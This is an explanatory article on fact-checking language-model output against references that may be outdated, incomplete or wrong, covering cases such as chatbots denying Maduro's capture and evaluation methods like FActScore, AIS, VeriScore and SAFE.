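# Checking AI claims against references that may be outdated, incomplete or wrong

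## How a model's claims are checked, and how the reference can fail

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text in which true and false statements look alike. The common way to tell them apart is to compare each statement with something outside the model, such as an encyclopedia, search results, an official record, or an answer key that people wrote in advance. Here, a claim is a single statement in a model's output that can be true or false. The reference is the text, record or answer key used to check the claim, and the checker is the person or model that compares the two and gives a verdict. A reference can be out of date, contain nothing on the point at issue, or have been wrong from the start, so a checker that trusts it can mark a correct claim wrong.

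On 3 January 2026, United States forces raided Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about the raid. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and denied both the invasion and the capture. The Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), which looked into the cause, reports that the version of ChatGPT *Wired* used had a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no training data, in September 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Chat*, the company's page on a model it ran in ChatGPT, also lists a cutoff of 30 September 2024. ChatGPT could search the web but did not do so for this question. It relied only on stored knowledge, which is what a model can state from training without any documents, and Maduro was in office in September 2024.

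The Tow Center, CJR's research partner, asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January and got the right answer because the system searched. Two days is too short to retrain the model, so CJR attributes the earlier error to the decision about when to search rather than to the old data. Searching uses computing power and slows the reply, so chatbots do not search every time. An automatic router decides whether to search based on the question's wording and context, but the companies do not disclose how it decides. Perplexity, a chatbot that advertises live search, had also told *Wired* that the capture had not happened. A company spokesperson said the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and therefore used less computation to answer it.

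In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus relays from *Wired*'s executive editor that Claude and Google's chatbot got the news of Nicolas Maduro's capture right, unlike ChatGPT. Marcus tried ChatGPT himself a couple of hours later, found the answer corrected, and supposed that OpenAI had patched it. If so, the patch did not work in every case. In a test from 5 January, reported in Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro's Capture* (2026), Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture and cited several sources, while ChatGPT treated the news reports as speculation and, on a question about international law, called the event fictitious. It also denied that Donald Trump was the sitting president. Republic World gives the model's cutoff as August 2025, but that mistake fits a cutoff of September 2024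 better, before Trump won the election.

Chatbots answer questions about fresh news much more accurately when they can search. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six chatbots 2,100 five-option questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. The chatbots tested both with and without search chose the right option 51 to 61% of the time without it and 89 to 97% with it. When questions contained a subtly false premise, chatbots that had scored 88 to 96% on well-formed questions scored only 19 to 70%, and the weakest chatbot accepted the invented fact 64% of the time.

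A checker can make a false rejection, which means rejecting a true claim, as ChatGPT did when it denied Maduro's capture, or a false acceptance, which means accepting a false one. A chatbot that never disputed its users would have been right about Maduro, but it would also have accepted many false claims about events that never happened.

### From an answer to a verdict

Checkers differ in detail, but most follow four steps: they split the output into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, retrieve evidence, and give a verdict. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) applies these steps to news stories that GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM wrote from prompts containing deliberate errors. One prompt asked for a report on Aryna Sabalenka's victory over Zheng Qinwen in the 2024 Australian Open final and dated the match 20 January, although it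 took place on 27 January.

The first step is to split the text into separate claims, because one sentence can contain several facts. Sabalenka won, she beat Zheng, and they played at Rod Laver Arena, but the date is wrong. A checker that gives the whole sentence a single verdict has to mark the true parts wrong or the false part right. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found a mixture of supported and unsupported facts in 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies. Yao and colleagues split their 92 stories by hand into 1,337 claims, leaving out whatever nobody could check, such as the remark that Sabalenka had a great match. *DecMetrics* (2025) similarly notes that a checker can penalise a model unfairly if it treats examples or hypotheticals as assertions.

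Splitting a claim into parts can also introduce errors. *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026), a paper on a recent fact-checking system, illustrates the step with the sentence "Earth is a blue, flat star". It lists the parts as "Earth is blue", "Earth is a star" and "Earth is round", but the last should be "Earth is flat". The mistake replaces a false claim with a true one, which good evidence would then confirm at a later step.

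Next, each claim has to make sense outside its paragraph. A search engine can't find useful evidence for a sentence such as "she won it on January 20", so the checker replaces pronouns with names and adds the time, place and participants. The procedure in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) adds this context before splitting the text into claims instead of afterward, then has a model confirm, using only the original text, that every sub-claim can stand on its own. Ignoring context leads to false acceptances. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a human check of biographies in which annotators counted a fact as supported if any Wikipedia page backed it, regardless of which person the sentence was about. Under that rule, a biography that combines facts about two people with the same name can pass on every claim.

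Retrieval then determines what evidence the checker sees. Yao and colleagues used each claim as a Google query. Eldifrawi and colleagues ask for dated evidence from both the time of the claim and the present, and direct the search towards primary sources such as official records. In the news test of Suzgun and colleagues, over 70% of errors arose because the chatbot found nothing useful or found a source on the same topic with different details. For a question about the share of Indians in the world's merchant marine, the BBC's Hindi service reported 7%, while the English pages that chatbots retrieved gave 10 to 12%. Both figures may be correct, because the sources' counts differed in scope and time, but a checker with only the English page would reject an accurate quotation of the Hindi one.

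The last step is to give a verdict. Eldifrawi and colleagues allow three: true, false and unverifiable. A whole passage is false if any claim in it is false, unverifiable if no claim is false but at least one is unverifiable, and true only if every claim is true. This rule is strict. If a checker wrongly rejects one true claim in ten, and its errors are independent, an answer made up of ten true claims has a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of being judged true.

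More evidence does not always improve a model's verdicts. GPT-4 left far fewer claims unassessed when Yao and colleagues gave it the search results, but it made more wrong assessments as well as more correct ones. It often gave a verdict even when the search had returned nothing.

### "Not supported" and "false"

Finding no evidence for a claim calls for a different verdict from finding evidence against it. *FEVER* (2018), a large collection of claims for checking against Wikipedia, has three labels. Annotators marked a claim Supported or Refuted if the sentences they had selected gave them, by themselves, strong reason to believe it true or false. They marked it NotEnoughInfo if no amount of information in Wikipedia could settle it. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) uses a scale from −1 for fully refuted through 0 for neither to 1 for fully supported. Scores at both ends assume that the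 sentences used as evidence are true, so a claim scores −1 if it would then have to be false. "Supported" therefore means only that the reference states or implies the claim. If the reference is wrong, a supported claim can be false and a refuted one true.

The annotators' instructions define a score of 0, the middle of the scale, as a claim equally likely to be true or false, but a lack of evidence doesn't make the odds even. If 90% of a model's claims are true and Wikipedia contains nothing on one of them, the sensible estimate for that claim stays near 90%, unless the gap is itself informative, as it sometimes is. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write a report of a volcanic eruption near Worcester, Massachusetts. A search that finds no other report is close to proof that there was no eruption, because a real one would have been widely reported. Another of their claims was that the town of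 Watertown would hold a free rave in Arsenal Park on 15 July 2024. A search that finds nothing about the rave is very weak evidence against that claim.

Some systems merge the two verdicts. Min and colleagues use one label, Not-supported, for both contradictions and gaps. They later sorted 30 of these verdicts on biographies written by Perplexity. In 13 cases, a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted the claim. In 7, the annotators had inferred an error because the page lacked something it should have contained, such as a film in an actress's entry. Five of the claims were subjective, and three of the verdicts were the annotators' own mistakes. A developer who sees only the merged label cannot tell whether to correct the model or look for a better source, and a reader may well assume a claim is false when the reference just doesn't cover it.

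Milder verdicts disappear in the same way. In one test set, Eldifrawi and colleagues moved 632 claims labeled misleading and 264 labeled partially true into the "false" class, where they make up 19% of the claims.

### Stale, incomplete and wrong references

A reference can be correct when it is written and later become outdated. SelfAware, a 2023 question set that draws on older ones, lists China as the most populous country, so a model that gives the current answer, India, is marked wrong. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared the answer keys of five popular question sets with information on the web in July 2025. Among questions whose answers change over time, between 24 and 64% of the keys' answers were out of date. GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17 to 24% of these questions, depending on the set. The study's automatic lookup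 of current facts was only about 90% accurate in a manual review, so some of the apparent ageing will be due to lookup errors.

An incomplete reference lacks information needed to check a claim. In one dialogue from the DiaHalu test set, a speaker credits Michael Jackson with "Dancing on the Dream" and calls it a favourite song. The dataset's only evidence is a statement that Jackson wrote *Dancing the Dream*, and the dialogue is labelled "factual". As Eldifrawi and colleagues point out, *Dancing the Dream* is a book of poetry. The evidence was true but omitted this fact, so the false claim was accepted.

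A wrong reference was mistaken from the start. Min and colleagues found one in Wikipedia's coverage of Sajid Nadiadwala, who directed the 2014 film *Kick*. The text credited him with various awards for a debut director, but the news article behind that sentence did not support it, and a table elsewhere in Wikipedia correctly listed only one award. Perplexity repeated the claim of multiple awards. A checker would have accepted the claim if it used the sentence and rejected it if it used the table. A newer copy fixes an outdated reference, but it may well preserve an error like this one.

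The checker may lack knowledge, as may the reference and the model being checked. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) lists real events from 2025 that happened after the period covered by several models' training. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had no stored knowledge that Myanmar's junta formally ended its state of emergency on 31 July 2025. A checker without that knowledge cannot tell on its own that a reference from June 2025 is out of date on this point.

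The people who write the answer key can also make mistakes. Annotators for Min and colleagues marked a claim that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported, but they had missed the fact on Wikipedia's page about the newspaper.

When a model contradicts a reference, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. Eldifrawi and colleagues found 375 test items on which three models, working from fresh search results, agreed with each other and contradicted the dataset's label. Human annotators reviewed 100 of these and largely preferred the newer evidence. Removing the suspect items raised the tested checker's accuracy on one dataset of real-world claims from 78% to 88%. That gain is weaker evidence of wrong labels than the human review, because the checker was also one of the three models. Deleting items on which a checker contradicts the label tends to raise its score whether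 or not the label was wrong.

### How often a rejection is mistaken

How far to trust a rejection depends on the model's accuracy as well as the checker's. Suppose a checker rejects 10% of true claims and 80% of false ones. If 70 of a model's 100 claims are true, the checker rejects 7 true claims and 24 false ones, so 7 of its 31 rejections, or 23%, are mistaken. If a better model makes 100 claims and 98 are true, the same checker rejects on average 9.8 true claims and 1.6 false ones, so 86% of its rejections are mistaken.

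If a share *p* of the claims is true, and the checker rejects true claims at rate *a* and false ones at rate *b*, the share of its rejections that are mistaken is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). With the rates above, mistaken rejections outnumber correct ones when more than eight in nine claims are true.

| True claims per 100 | True claims rejected | False claims rejected | Mistaken share of rejections | Checker's overall accuracy |
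|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 7 | 24 | 23% | 87% |
| 90 | 9 | 8 | 53% | 89% |
| 98 | 9.8 | 1.6 | 86% | 90% |

Overall accuracy rises slightly while the rejections become nearly useless, so a developer who tracks only accuracy will miss the problem. The acceptances become more reliable, with the share of accepted claims that are false falling from 9% in the top row to under half a percent in the bottom row.

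The example probably understates the mistaken share because it holds both rates fixed. A better model may make true claims that are newer or more obscure than anything in the reference, and its remaining errors may be harder to spot. Either change would raise the mistaken share.

Researchers hold four views on what a checker should do when the reference may be flawed. The first is that the checker should judge the claim by the reference alone and ignore any other information it has. The second is that someone should correct the reference with newer or fuller evidence before the checker rules on the claim. The third is that the checker should weigh the reference against its own knowledge and overrule the reference when there is good reason to doubt it. The fourth is that a judge can rule without any reference, for instance after two models argue for opposing answers.

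## The view that the reference should decide

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines an exact standard, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), for judging a claim by the reference alone.

Under AIS, a system makes a claim and names the passages it relies on. The claim passes if an ordinary listener would agree with the sentence "According to these passages, [claim]." Suppose a passage gives George Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The claim that he was 25 when the album came out passes, even though the passage doesn't give his age, because the listener can work it out from the dates.

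Rashkin and colleagues tell raters to be strict and to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy. In one training example, a system dates the opening of the New York subway to "late 1904", but its source gives only the year. Raters must mark the answer as not fully attributable. The subway did open in late 1904, on 27 October, so raters who applied the standard correctly would reject a true statement. Rashkin and colleagues describe the check as "necessary but not sufficient" for good text and leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation.

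Wikipedia's editors work under a similar rule. The April 2024 wording of its verifiability policy bars them from adding anything that no reliable source has published, even if they are sure it is true. The burden of proof is on whoever adds the material, and other editors may remove an unsourced statement without showing that it is false. This suits an encyclopedia written by strangers, since readers can't check an editor's expertise but can look up a citation. An older version of the policy set the threshold for inclusion at "verifiability, not truth". *Verifiable but not false*, an explanatory essay on Wikipedia, argues that this doesn't mean the encyclopedia is unconcerned with truth. Unlike AIS raters, editors must also judge the source. They need publications with a reputation for fact-checking, and several good ones for an exceptional claim.

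In some settings the text largely defines the right answer. If a shop's returns policy gives customers 30 days, a chatbot that promises 60 is wrong, even if most shops allow 60. The same goes for the notice period in a lease or the maximum fine in a statute. Rashkin and colleagues compare their task to legal practice, where lawyers ask whether a norm covers a set of circumstances.

Tying the checker to a text also makes its verdicts repeatable, though the check still takes judgment. Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators rate each example, and pairs of annotators agreed on 88 to 92% of attribution ratings, depending on the dataset. Two of the paper's authors also rated 50 summaries and 50 conversational answers, and agreement with them was lower, at 86% for the summaries and 78% for the answers. Many of the disputes over conversational answers concerned names, such as whether a passage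 about "mayer" supports a claim about John Mayer.

### FActScore

Min and colleagues turned the view into a score in 2023, and later checkers of long answers built on it. *OpenFActScore* (2025), for instance, rebuilds it with open-source models. Min and colleagues asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and the search-based PerplexityAI for a biography of each of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from the famous to the obscure. InstructGPT split the biographies into single claims, which the paper calls "atomic facts", and human annotators corrected the splits. Fact-checkers then marked each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the person. This cost about $4 per biography.

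For an answer *y* containing a set of claims *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

*f*(*y*) = (number of claims in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of claims in *A*).

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answered. A biography with 24 supported claims out of 30 scores 80%. The average excludes refusals, so a model can raise its score by declining hard questions. It can also do so by making only safe claims. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often a model refuses and how many claims it makes.

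They state three assumptions:

1. Nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim.
2. Every claim matters equally.
3. Pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the pair comes reasonably close to meeting these conditions. When two annotators labelled the same claims, they agreed on 88 to 96% of them, and about 70% of the disagreements were over claims that were open to debate. For example, the title of Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer calls him an inventor, although he commercialised the metal detector rather than inventing it. The article on the Australian politician Tim Fischer gives two different years for the start of his term as ambassador to the Holy See. They also weight all claims equally for convenience, so a false claim that someone went to prison lowers a model's score no more than a wrong middle name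 does.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. The published breakdown implies that irrelevant claims count as failures. This affects PerplexityAI most, because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant claims, its score would be about 85%. Scores were much lower for little-known people. ChatGPT's fell from 80% for the most famous group to 16% for the most obscure, and PerplexityAI's roughly halved even though it could search.

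FActScore also gives good evidence that a reference keeps the checker's own errors out of the verdict. To save money, Min and colleagues tried replacing the fact-checkers with a model. In one version ChatGPT judged each claim from memory, and in another it first read passages from the person's Wikipedia page.

| Biographies written by | Supported, according to human fact-checkers | Supported, according to ChatGPT from memory | Supported, according to ChatGPT with Wikipedia passages |
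|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

Checking from memory, ChatGPT approved 90% of the claims in its own biographies, while people could find support for only 58%. Its estimate for PerplexityAI looks accurate only because its errors happened to cancel out. On a measure of how well it picked out unsupported claims, where 100 is perfect, it scored 25 from memory and 66 with the passages.

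Checking claims against a Wikipedia page also addresses the worry that a model's confident tone will mislead a checker, because tone doesn't affect what the page contains. A checker that relies on its own sense of what is plausible will tend to accept fluent false sentences along with the true ones. Citations can be just as misleading when nobody opens them. PerplexityAI attached a citation to 36% of its supported sentences and 38% of its unsupported ones.

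A weak checker can still read its own assumptions into a reference. Min and colleagues gave one of the smaller models they tested passages from Samuel Oboh's Wikipedia page, and it accepted the claim that he is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect, which neither supports the claim nor rules it out, since a person can be both Canadian and Nigerian.

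### Claims that nobody can verify

FActScore treats everything in an answer as a claim to check, which works for biographies but poorly for most other writing. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that SAFE, a successor to FActScore that checks claims against Google results, extracted "claims" such as "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number". Their measure, VeriScore, extracts only statements that describe a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to check them. It skips opinions, advice and fiction. It extracted about two claims per sentence from GPT-4's biographies and 0.03 from its short stories. Human raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons.

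VeriScore also penalises answers that make too few claims, using a formula from SAFE. If an answer makes *n* claims and the search results support *S* of them, its precision is *P* = *S*/*n* and its recall is *R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1), where *K* is the median number of claims in answers to that kind of prompt. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If *K* is 20, an answer with ten claims, all supported, would get 67% from VeriScore and 100% from FActScore.

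A statement can be unverifiable because it isn't a factual claim or because the checker found no evidence about it. VeriScore excludes the first type from its count but counts the second against the model. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with up to ten Google results each. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, had no evidence on at least one part of 128, and conflicted with each other on 7. Because contradictions were rare, they merged everything except "supported" into a single "unsupported" category. Only 6% of the 144 claims in that category had clear evidence against them.

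One unsupported claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the period. Song and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether an unsupported claim was invented.

Recent papers still use the merged category. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the checker. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) requires the judge model to give a score of zero when facts are "contradicted, missing, or unverifiable".

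As a compromise, *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds an "undecidable" verdict that carries half the penalty of "unsupported", partly because an undecidable claim may be accurate but lack context. This has a limited effect. If the 9 contradicted claims in Song and colleagues' sample counted in full and the other 135 counted half, the contradictions would still make up only 12% of the total penalty.

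### True claims that the source lacks

Suppose an answer makes 20 claims. The source supports 18, one is true but missing from the source, and one is made up. The answer scores 90%. Deleting either of the two unsupported claims raises the score to about 95%, even if the deleted claim is the true one.

People also fail the standard when they know more than the source contains. Rashkin and colleagues applied AIS to reference summaries of news articles, taken from highlights that journalists had written for their own stories. Of the summaries that raters could understand, only 54% passed. In one, the journalist wrote that the football club Blackpool was bottom of its division, which was not in the article. The journalist probably knew the league table and assumed that readers did too.

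How much this matters for FActScore depends on how often unsupported claims are true. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about little-known people. They found support for three, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention. If one in ten of the unsupported claims about the most obscure people is true, ChatGPT's score for that group would rise from 16% to about 24%. A sample of 30 is too small to rule out a share of one in four, but even then the score would stay below 40%. Most of the fall from 80% therefore seems to come from ChatGPT's errors rather than gaps in Wikipedia, although some true facts about obscure people may be missing from the web too.

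FActScore did worse in a later test. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three annotators judge 786 claims from biographies, using the whole internet. The automatic version of FActScore matched the majority verdict on only 70% of them. The researchers think this is mainly because it checks claims against a single Wikipedia page. For example, it rejected the claim, from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. The film's director is named on its own Wikipedia page but not on Flaherty's.

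A defender of the view can fairly reply that the checker just needs a larger reference. It could use all of Wikipedia, or a library, and still let the reference decide. That would fix the Hackford error, and the checker would have found Wardere's memoir if the library held it. But every reference leaves some facts out. In the same study, a checker that consulted both Wikipedia and Google rated GPT-4o's biographies 90 to 95% accurate. With the example rates given earlier, mistaken rejections outnumber correct ones once accuracy passes eight in nine, or about 89%. A model that states more true facts can also score below one that states fewer, if the extra facts are missing from the reference.

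### Support by a text and support by the evidence

The more basic objection is that a text can support a claim that the best evidence contradicts. AIS fixes the time at which a listener interprets the claim, but it does not limit the age of the source. Months after Nicolás Maduro's capture, an encyclopedia page from 2025 would still support the claim that he is president of Venezuela.

The problem grows when a system picks its own sources. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) measures whether each cited page supports the claim attached to it, and notes that a system can do well on this while citing the wrong pages. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) grades the choice of source separately from how accurately the answer represents it. For most of the models it tested, the rate of unsuitable sources nearly doubled on high-stakes questions, which a check of whether the sources support the claims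 would miss. An answer can also be correct while its citations fail to support it, as *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) points out.

Those who want the checker to follow its source reply that nobody can audit a checker that is free to depart from it. *SEVA* (2026) describes a checker whose verdicts can be audited. Given a claim about 500 participants from 12 countries and a source that describes 500 volunteers from 8 nations, it lists the participants as a match and the countries as a mismatch. A reader can confirm both in seconds. If the checker had accepted "12 countries" based on its training data, the reader would have had no text to check that verdict against. The checker might also make the same mistake as the model it is checking. A checker with no data after September 2024 would have rejected an accurate news report and agreed with ChatGPT that the raid on Caracas never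 happened.

This reply is convincing against a checker that overrules its source from memory, particularly given how badly ChatGPT did that way. It is much less convincing against a checker that overrules one document by citing another, because the reader can open both. But if the evidence changes from week to week, the scores change too, and a developer can't tell whether the model or the search results improved. A fixed reference avoids this problem, so it is worth keeping for tracking a single model over a short period, provided that nobody reads the score as a measure of truth.

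Deferring to the reference is right when the question is about the text itself, such as whether a summary matches its article, whether a footnote supports its sentence, or what a contract requires. It is also right for company rules and most questions of statute law, as long as the checker has the version in force on the relevant date and knows when something outside the text, such as a court ruling on what the statute means, has changed the answer.

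The objection is right when the text only reports on the world, as biographies, news stories and scientific papers do. A passage in such a text is evidence about the answer, and newer or better evidence can outweigh it. Claims that sound alike can differ in this respect. A hospital's protocol settles whether the hospital allows a certain dose of a drug, but it is only evidence about whether the dose is safe. If the protocol is outdated, a checker that treats it as decisive on safety will keep rejecting the correct answer until someone updates it.

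## The view that the reference should be repaired

People who want references repaired would update that protocol and have the checker keep following it. They attribute such false rejections to the reference, and for many facts the correct information is already available. When a company replaces its chief executive or a footballer changes clubs, somebody soon publishes the news. A checker that uses this news can assess the claim without relying on its own judgment, and anyone who doubts the verdict can read the same page.

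A checker can run a new web search for every claim, or gather timestamped evidence and sort it chronologically. The people who maintain an answer key can also let others dispute its labels and correct those that turn out to be wrong.

### Live search

The best-known checker that searches the web for each claim is SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024. It keeps the outline of FActScore but replaces the Wikipedia page with Google results. A language model carries out each step:

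1. It splits the answer into single claims, using FActScore's prompt with a short task description added.
2. It rewrites vague references, for instance by replacing a pronoun with a name.
3. It decides whether the claim is worth checking and labels the rest "irrelevant".
4. It writes a search query and reads the snippets, the few lines of text that Google shows under each link. It repeats this until it has made five queries.
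5. It reasons over the snippets and labels the claim "supported" or "not supported".

Song and colleagues found that the third step also removes some claims that a checker could verify. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a modified SAFE on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and added a filter to remove statements that a Google search could not verify or refute.

SAFE's verdicts matched those of crowdsourced annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind's New Research Shows LLMs Can Outperform Humans in Fact-Checking*. SAFE was right in 76 of a random sample of 100 disagreements, and it cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators. VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports a debate over the word "superhuman".

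If SAFE and the annotators were right whenever they agreed, SAFE's accuracy over all the claims would be about 93% (72% plus 76% of the remaining 28%), and the annotators' at most 79%. Both figures would be lower if SAFE and the annotators sometimes made the same mistake, which a sample of disagreements cannot show. The comparison also put the annotators at a disadvantage. As Song and colleagues point out, the claims came from FActScore's biographies, and Min and colleagues had told their annotators to mark what English Wikipedia supported. An annotator who correctly reported that Wikipedia lacked a true claim could therefore be marked wrong, while SAFE, which could search the whole web, was marked right. Some of SAFE's 76 wins may come from its larger reference rather than better judgement, but that would still support repairing the reference.

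Snippets are weak evidence, though. Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which SAFE accepted the claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations, after its five queries returned repetitive and misleading snippets. Their own checker made one query, processed the top five results more carefully and got the answer right.

The weakness matters more for technical writing, where the support for a sentence may be spread over a whole paper. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran SAFE on 621 sentences from research reports written by AI systems. It recognised only 41% of the supported sentences, and roughly half of its rejections were wrong. Strict scoring explains part of this, because a sentence failed unless SAFE found support for every claim in it. With the same model, GPT-4.1, a checker that summarised whole documents and then asked follow-up questions about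 them recognised 88% of the supported sentences. However, that checker had also helped to correct the test labels.

### Facts that keep changing

In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, checked the claim that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and labelled the claim accurate, citing PayPal's website. But Enrique Lores had replaced him on 1 March. The case comes from *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026), which collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported training cutoff among the models it used.

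Search helped every model that Walters and colleagues tried. Luna judged 56% of claims correctly from stored knowledge and 98% with its own web search, excluding cases where it declined to answer. When the researchers gave seven model set-ups identical search results, accuracy rose by 27 to 42 percentage points.

The remaining errors clustered where models had read only snippets. Across the seven set-ups, 6.4% of those answers were stale, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. This gap does not prove that opening pages helps, since models may open pages more often for easier questions. An experiment on athletes who had changed clubs gives stronger evidence. When Google's Gemma 4 31B had to find the right page among the search results, it endorsed the old club in 14 of 50 cases, all without opening a page. When the researchers put the athlete's Wikipedia page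 in the prompt, it never endorsed the old club. With the same change, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from 11 errors in 47 cases to one in 50.

The much smaller Qwen3 8B still made 8 errors in 49 when given the page, down from 16. To see why, Walters and colleagues measured which club the model favoured at each layer, or successive stage, of its computation. In the failed cases, the model favoured the new club early in the upper layers but the old club in the last few. The prompt for this test also stated the old club as a fact, so the page had to outweigh both that statement and the model's stored knowledge.

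Questions that take several steps are harder. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 49% correctly from stored knowledge and 70% with search. Its real accuracy was probably higher, because the answer keys contained errors. In 76% of the errors that Hu and colleagues found in the keys, the correct answer had changed since someone wrote the key.

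They then traced each failure by checking whether the search had returned the necessary evidence and rerunning the question with only that evidence. If the model now succeeded, they restored the other search results, and if it failed again, they attributed the failure to distraction. In 89% of the failures they reviewed for GPT-5.4, the search had returned the necessary evidence and the model still went wrong. Adding the missing evidence would therefore have fixed only about one failure in nine. Hu and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to distraction, so a search that returned only the right pages would have fixed many more. The rates will have shifted with newer models, but the result explains why live search is only a partial repair. A search can return the current page along with several outdated ones, and the checker still has to choose between them.

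### Dated evidence

Dates are an obvious aid in choosing between conflicting sources. AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, labels the claim that ivermectin is a treatment for coronavirus "conflicting evidence", because the evidence at the time was too limited to settle it. Clinical trials in 2021 and 2022 found no meaningful benefit, so a checker that has the trials and can tell from the dates that they came later can call the claim false.

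In CAAFC, the fact-checking system of Eldifrawi and colleagues, a model first names the smallest set of primary sources that could settle the claims. CAAFC then sends the claims, their date and the list of sources to Google's AI Mode, which summarises search results, and asks it for time-stamped information. The summary is meant to cover both the date of the claims and the present, in chronological order and with links. The checker must base its verdict on this evidence alone.

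The same material can expose an outdated label. Eldifrawi and colleagues used it to flag 375 items on which three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-OSS-120B) all contradicted the label: 57 of the 500 test claims in AVeriTeC, 73 of the 733 items in CoverBench and 245 of the 5,000 in FACTors. The models then compared the old evidence with the new and voted on which was better, considering how current each text was and how much context it gave.

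Some of these flags are mistakes. For example, AVeriTeC labels as true a claim that the US Surgeon General "previously said" masks were not effective in protecting the general public from coronavirus. The newer evidence describes how he discouraged the public from wearing masks in February and March 2020 and officials later reversed the advice. All three models labeled the claim false, apparently because the advice had changed. But the claim is about what he said earlier, which the new evidence doesn't contradict.

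Another claim was that Mexico was on "red alert" because criminals were kidnapping children for their organs. The search returned an account of Donald Trump's Covid-19 diagnosis, so the models sensibly answered "unverifiable", which contradicted the dataset's label of "false". Eldifrawi and colleagues count such cases as labels that don't match the evidence, but here the label was fine and the search had failed.

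Annotators reviewed 100 flagged items and largely preferred the newer evidence, but their review would not have caught the second mistake. It covered only items where one text supported the claim and the other refuted it. The annotators were also told to consider how recent each text was and to take their verdict from the text they preferred. Their close agreement with the models therefore shows that people applying similar criteria make similar choices, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are true.

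Newer evidence can also be about the wrong subject. CoverBench contains the claim that net interest expense rose by 1.0% from 2017 to 2018. The dataset's evidence comes from the accounts of the company that took delivery of the cruise ship *Norwegian Bliss*, where the expense rose from $267.8 million to $270.4 million, so the claim is right. The claim doesn't name the company, and Google's summary instead gave the US government's interest payments, which rose by about 16%. The models chose the original evidence over Google's for 63 CoverBench claims, which Eldifrawi and colleagues attribute to a lack of information on the open web about the individuals or companies involved.

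A model can also have the right subject but check the claim against the wrong period. In October 2020 someone claimed that Joe and Jill Biden's income had increased recently. Two of the models confirmed the claim because the couple's income rose in 2023. The same evidence showed that their income had fallen from $985,000 in 2019 to about $607,000 in 2020.

It is hard to tell from these tests how much newer evidence improves verdicts. After Eldifrawi and colleagues removed the suspect items, switching from the datasets' evidence to newer evidence raised CAAFC's accuracy by 1.4 points on AVeriTeC, 1.9 on CoverBench and 0.5 on FACTors. These gains may understate the benefit, because newer evidence was most likely to change the verdict on the items they removed. Leaving out the step that looks for primary sources made no significant difference.

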